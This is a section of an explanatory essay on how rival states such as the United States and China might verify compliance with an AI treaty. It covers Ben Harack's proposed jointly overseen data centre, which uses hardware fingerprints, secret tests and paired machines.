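### A verifier for rival states

Verification is hardest when the parties are rival states, because there may be no company, court or regulator that both of them trust. In *AI Verification*, Ben Harack (2026) considers a possible AI treaty between the United States and China. Each side might have to show that it isn't using civilian computers for military purposes, or that it isn't building a superintelligence, but neither would want to reveal its models or data.

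Traditional inspections don't solve this problem, because human inspectors can remember secrets. They can also learn almost nothing about what a computer is calculating by standing next to it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack is an affiliate, points out. A program can do better, since both sides can read all its code beforehand and confirm that it will reveal only the agreed result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

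The trial relied on the kind of secure hardware that companies already sell. Harack thinks such hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to bet on it against a determined great power. For the most sensitive secrets, he proposes a data centre that both sides oversee:

1. The state under inspection runs its computations at home, on hardware that produces published fingerprints of the data and code. The other state must have reason to believe these fingerprints are genuine.
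2. It later brings the data and code to the neutral data centre, where a program checks them against the fingerprints.
3. The other state supplies its tests, which also stay secret. A test for knowledge of biological weapons might contain such knowledge, and a state that saw the tests in advance could prepare its model to pass them.
4. The data centre runs the tests and releases only the result.

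The two states don't need a shared trust anchor for the code, because each can have its own experts read it. The machines are harder to check, because one state may have designed the chips or be better at tampering with them. Wheeler's difficulty with establishing that two chips are equal also applies. The states could run every test on two machines, one built by each side, and accept a result only if both machines agree. Rivals have little reason to collude, so this would be strong protection against a forged result. But each state would have to load its secrets onto a machine that the other had built.

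The scheme also covers only computers with the fingerprinting hardware, so the states would need another way to look for secret data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a system secure enough for state secrets might take a few years of intense effort to build, while checks on less sensitive computations are possible today on a limited scale. Even then, only governments with enough expertise could inspect the code and machines themselves, so a smaller state that joined the treaty would have to choose whose experts to trust.
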